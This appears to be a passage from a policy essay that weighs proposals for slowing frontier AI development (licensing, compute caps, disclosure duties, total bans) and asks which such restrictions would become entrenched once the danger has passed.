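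Carlsmith argues that governments should at least build the ability to slow AI development if evidence shows that they must. He says that critics who reject this, while admitting that humanity might need to slow down to survive, are in effect planning to die if it does. But he also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he objects to regimes designed only to prohibit. His preferred regime would allow safety research and harmless uses of AI, and would approve each new level of capability once developers had met the standard for it. He also suggests sunset clauses and several independent overseers to make entrenchment and abuse less likely.

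Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, help companies guard their secrets and require developers to report on their work. Taxpayers would bear more of the cost than the industry. Winter and Bullock oppose both a ban on AI research and a system like the FDA's, in which companies could develop only what they had already proved safe.

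Part of Winter and Bullock's case is that legislators guess badly about new technology. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to correct the $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions.

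They acknowledge that regulators with a particular power may start to see too many reasons to use it, and rely on elected politicians to supervise those regulators. Their strategy would also create an agency with staff, a budget and an incentive to find work, much as premise 1 requires. But the people who can recognise a dangerous model are also best placed to recognise a safe one. Without them, a government would have to rely on someone else to judge when a restriction was no longer necessary, probably a company that wanted it removed.

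Waiting is also risky, since Callander expects the industry to become harder to regulate as it grows. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody works out a good one now. A legislature rushing to act after an accident is unlikely to think much about how the restriction should end.

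### Four regimes and their defenders

The entrenchment argument applies much better to some restrictions than to others. The table covers the case where the danger has passed and everyone knows it.

| Regime | Likely defenders | Likely opponents | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Auditors and people who use the information | Hardly anyone, if the duties are light | Stays in force and does little harm |
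| Licensing | Licence holders, their shareholders and the licensing agency | Newcomers, and licence holders who want to expand | Hardest to repeal |
| Cap on training compute | Companies content to sell the models they have | Companies that expect to overtake the leader | Loses force unless officials keep lowering it |
| Total ban | Inspectors, and sellers of whatever competes with AI | Would-be developers, probably fewer each year | Lasts until a foreign rival or a related industry challenges it |

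Disclosure duties could last because nobody would bother to repeal them. According to Winter and Bullock, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. A more demanding version would create more defenders. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. He sees this as a first step towards slowing AI down. Developers who expect the later steps may fight it harder than its cost alone would justify.

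Licensing fits the argument best, because it can create rents for the companies it regulates. Suppose a licence keeps out enough rivals to add $5 billion a year to a developer's profits. At 5% interest, that adds $100 billion to the company's market value. Pension funds that buy its shares at the higher price earn only a normal return, but they would lose heavily if the licensing rule were repealed. This is Tullock's transitional gains trap, with far more money at stake than in the taxi trade.

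The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Sanders's plan to India's "License Raj", under which large firms hired lawyers and cultivated officials until their licences became an advantage over smaller rivals. The comparison fits the charters that Sanders would require after his pause better than the pause, which would apply to every firm and so give none of them a licence to profit from. Even the charters would create little rent if any competent newcomer could get one quickly.

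**A cap on training compute** could also suit some of the companies it restricts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Each company would probably like its rivals to spend less on research, and a cap makes them all do so at once, much as the limit on dye did for the factories. The leader would keep its lead and have more computing power to sell, though prices might fall if every company did the same. A company in second place would have more reason to want the cap lifted.

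Larsen and Dean intend the cap to be temporary. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by about a year, which governments should use to arrange something more durable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei has separately asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. If the waiver remained in force after the danger had passed, the companies might use it to prolong a profitable slowdown.

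A fixed limit on the computation used to train each model would weaken by itself. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after four years developers could stay within the limit and train models that would take 64 times that much computation today. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain its effect, so inaction would favour the developers.

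A total ban on frontier AI leaves no licensed producers to defend it for the sake of their rents. Its beneficiaries would be people who compete with advanced AI or enforce the ban. Many of them, such as workers who kept their jobs, would belong to large groups that are hard to organise, though unions and professional associations could speak for some of them.

But a total ban also leaves no producer to oppose it. Consumers would probably miss superintelligent systems less than drinkers missed alcohol under Prohibition, because nobody has used one. Companies selling the less capable AI that remained legal would be the most likely to campaign for repeal, since they would still have researchers, data centres and customers who wanted something better. A ban that stopped only the most dangerous systems would therefore be easier to lift than one that closed the whole industry.
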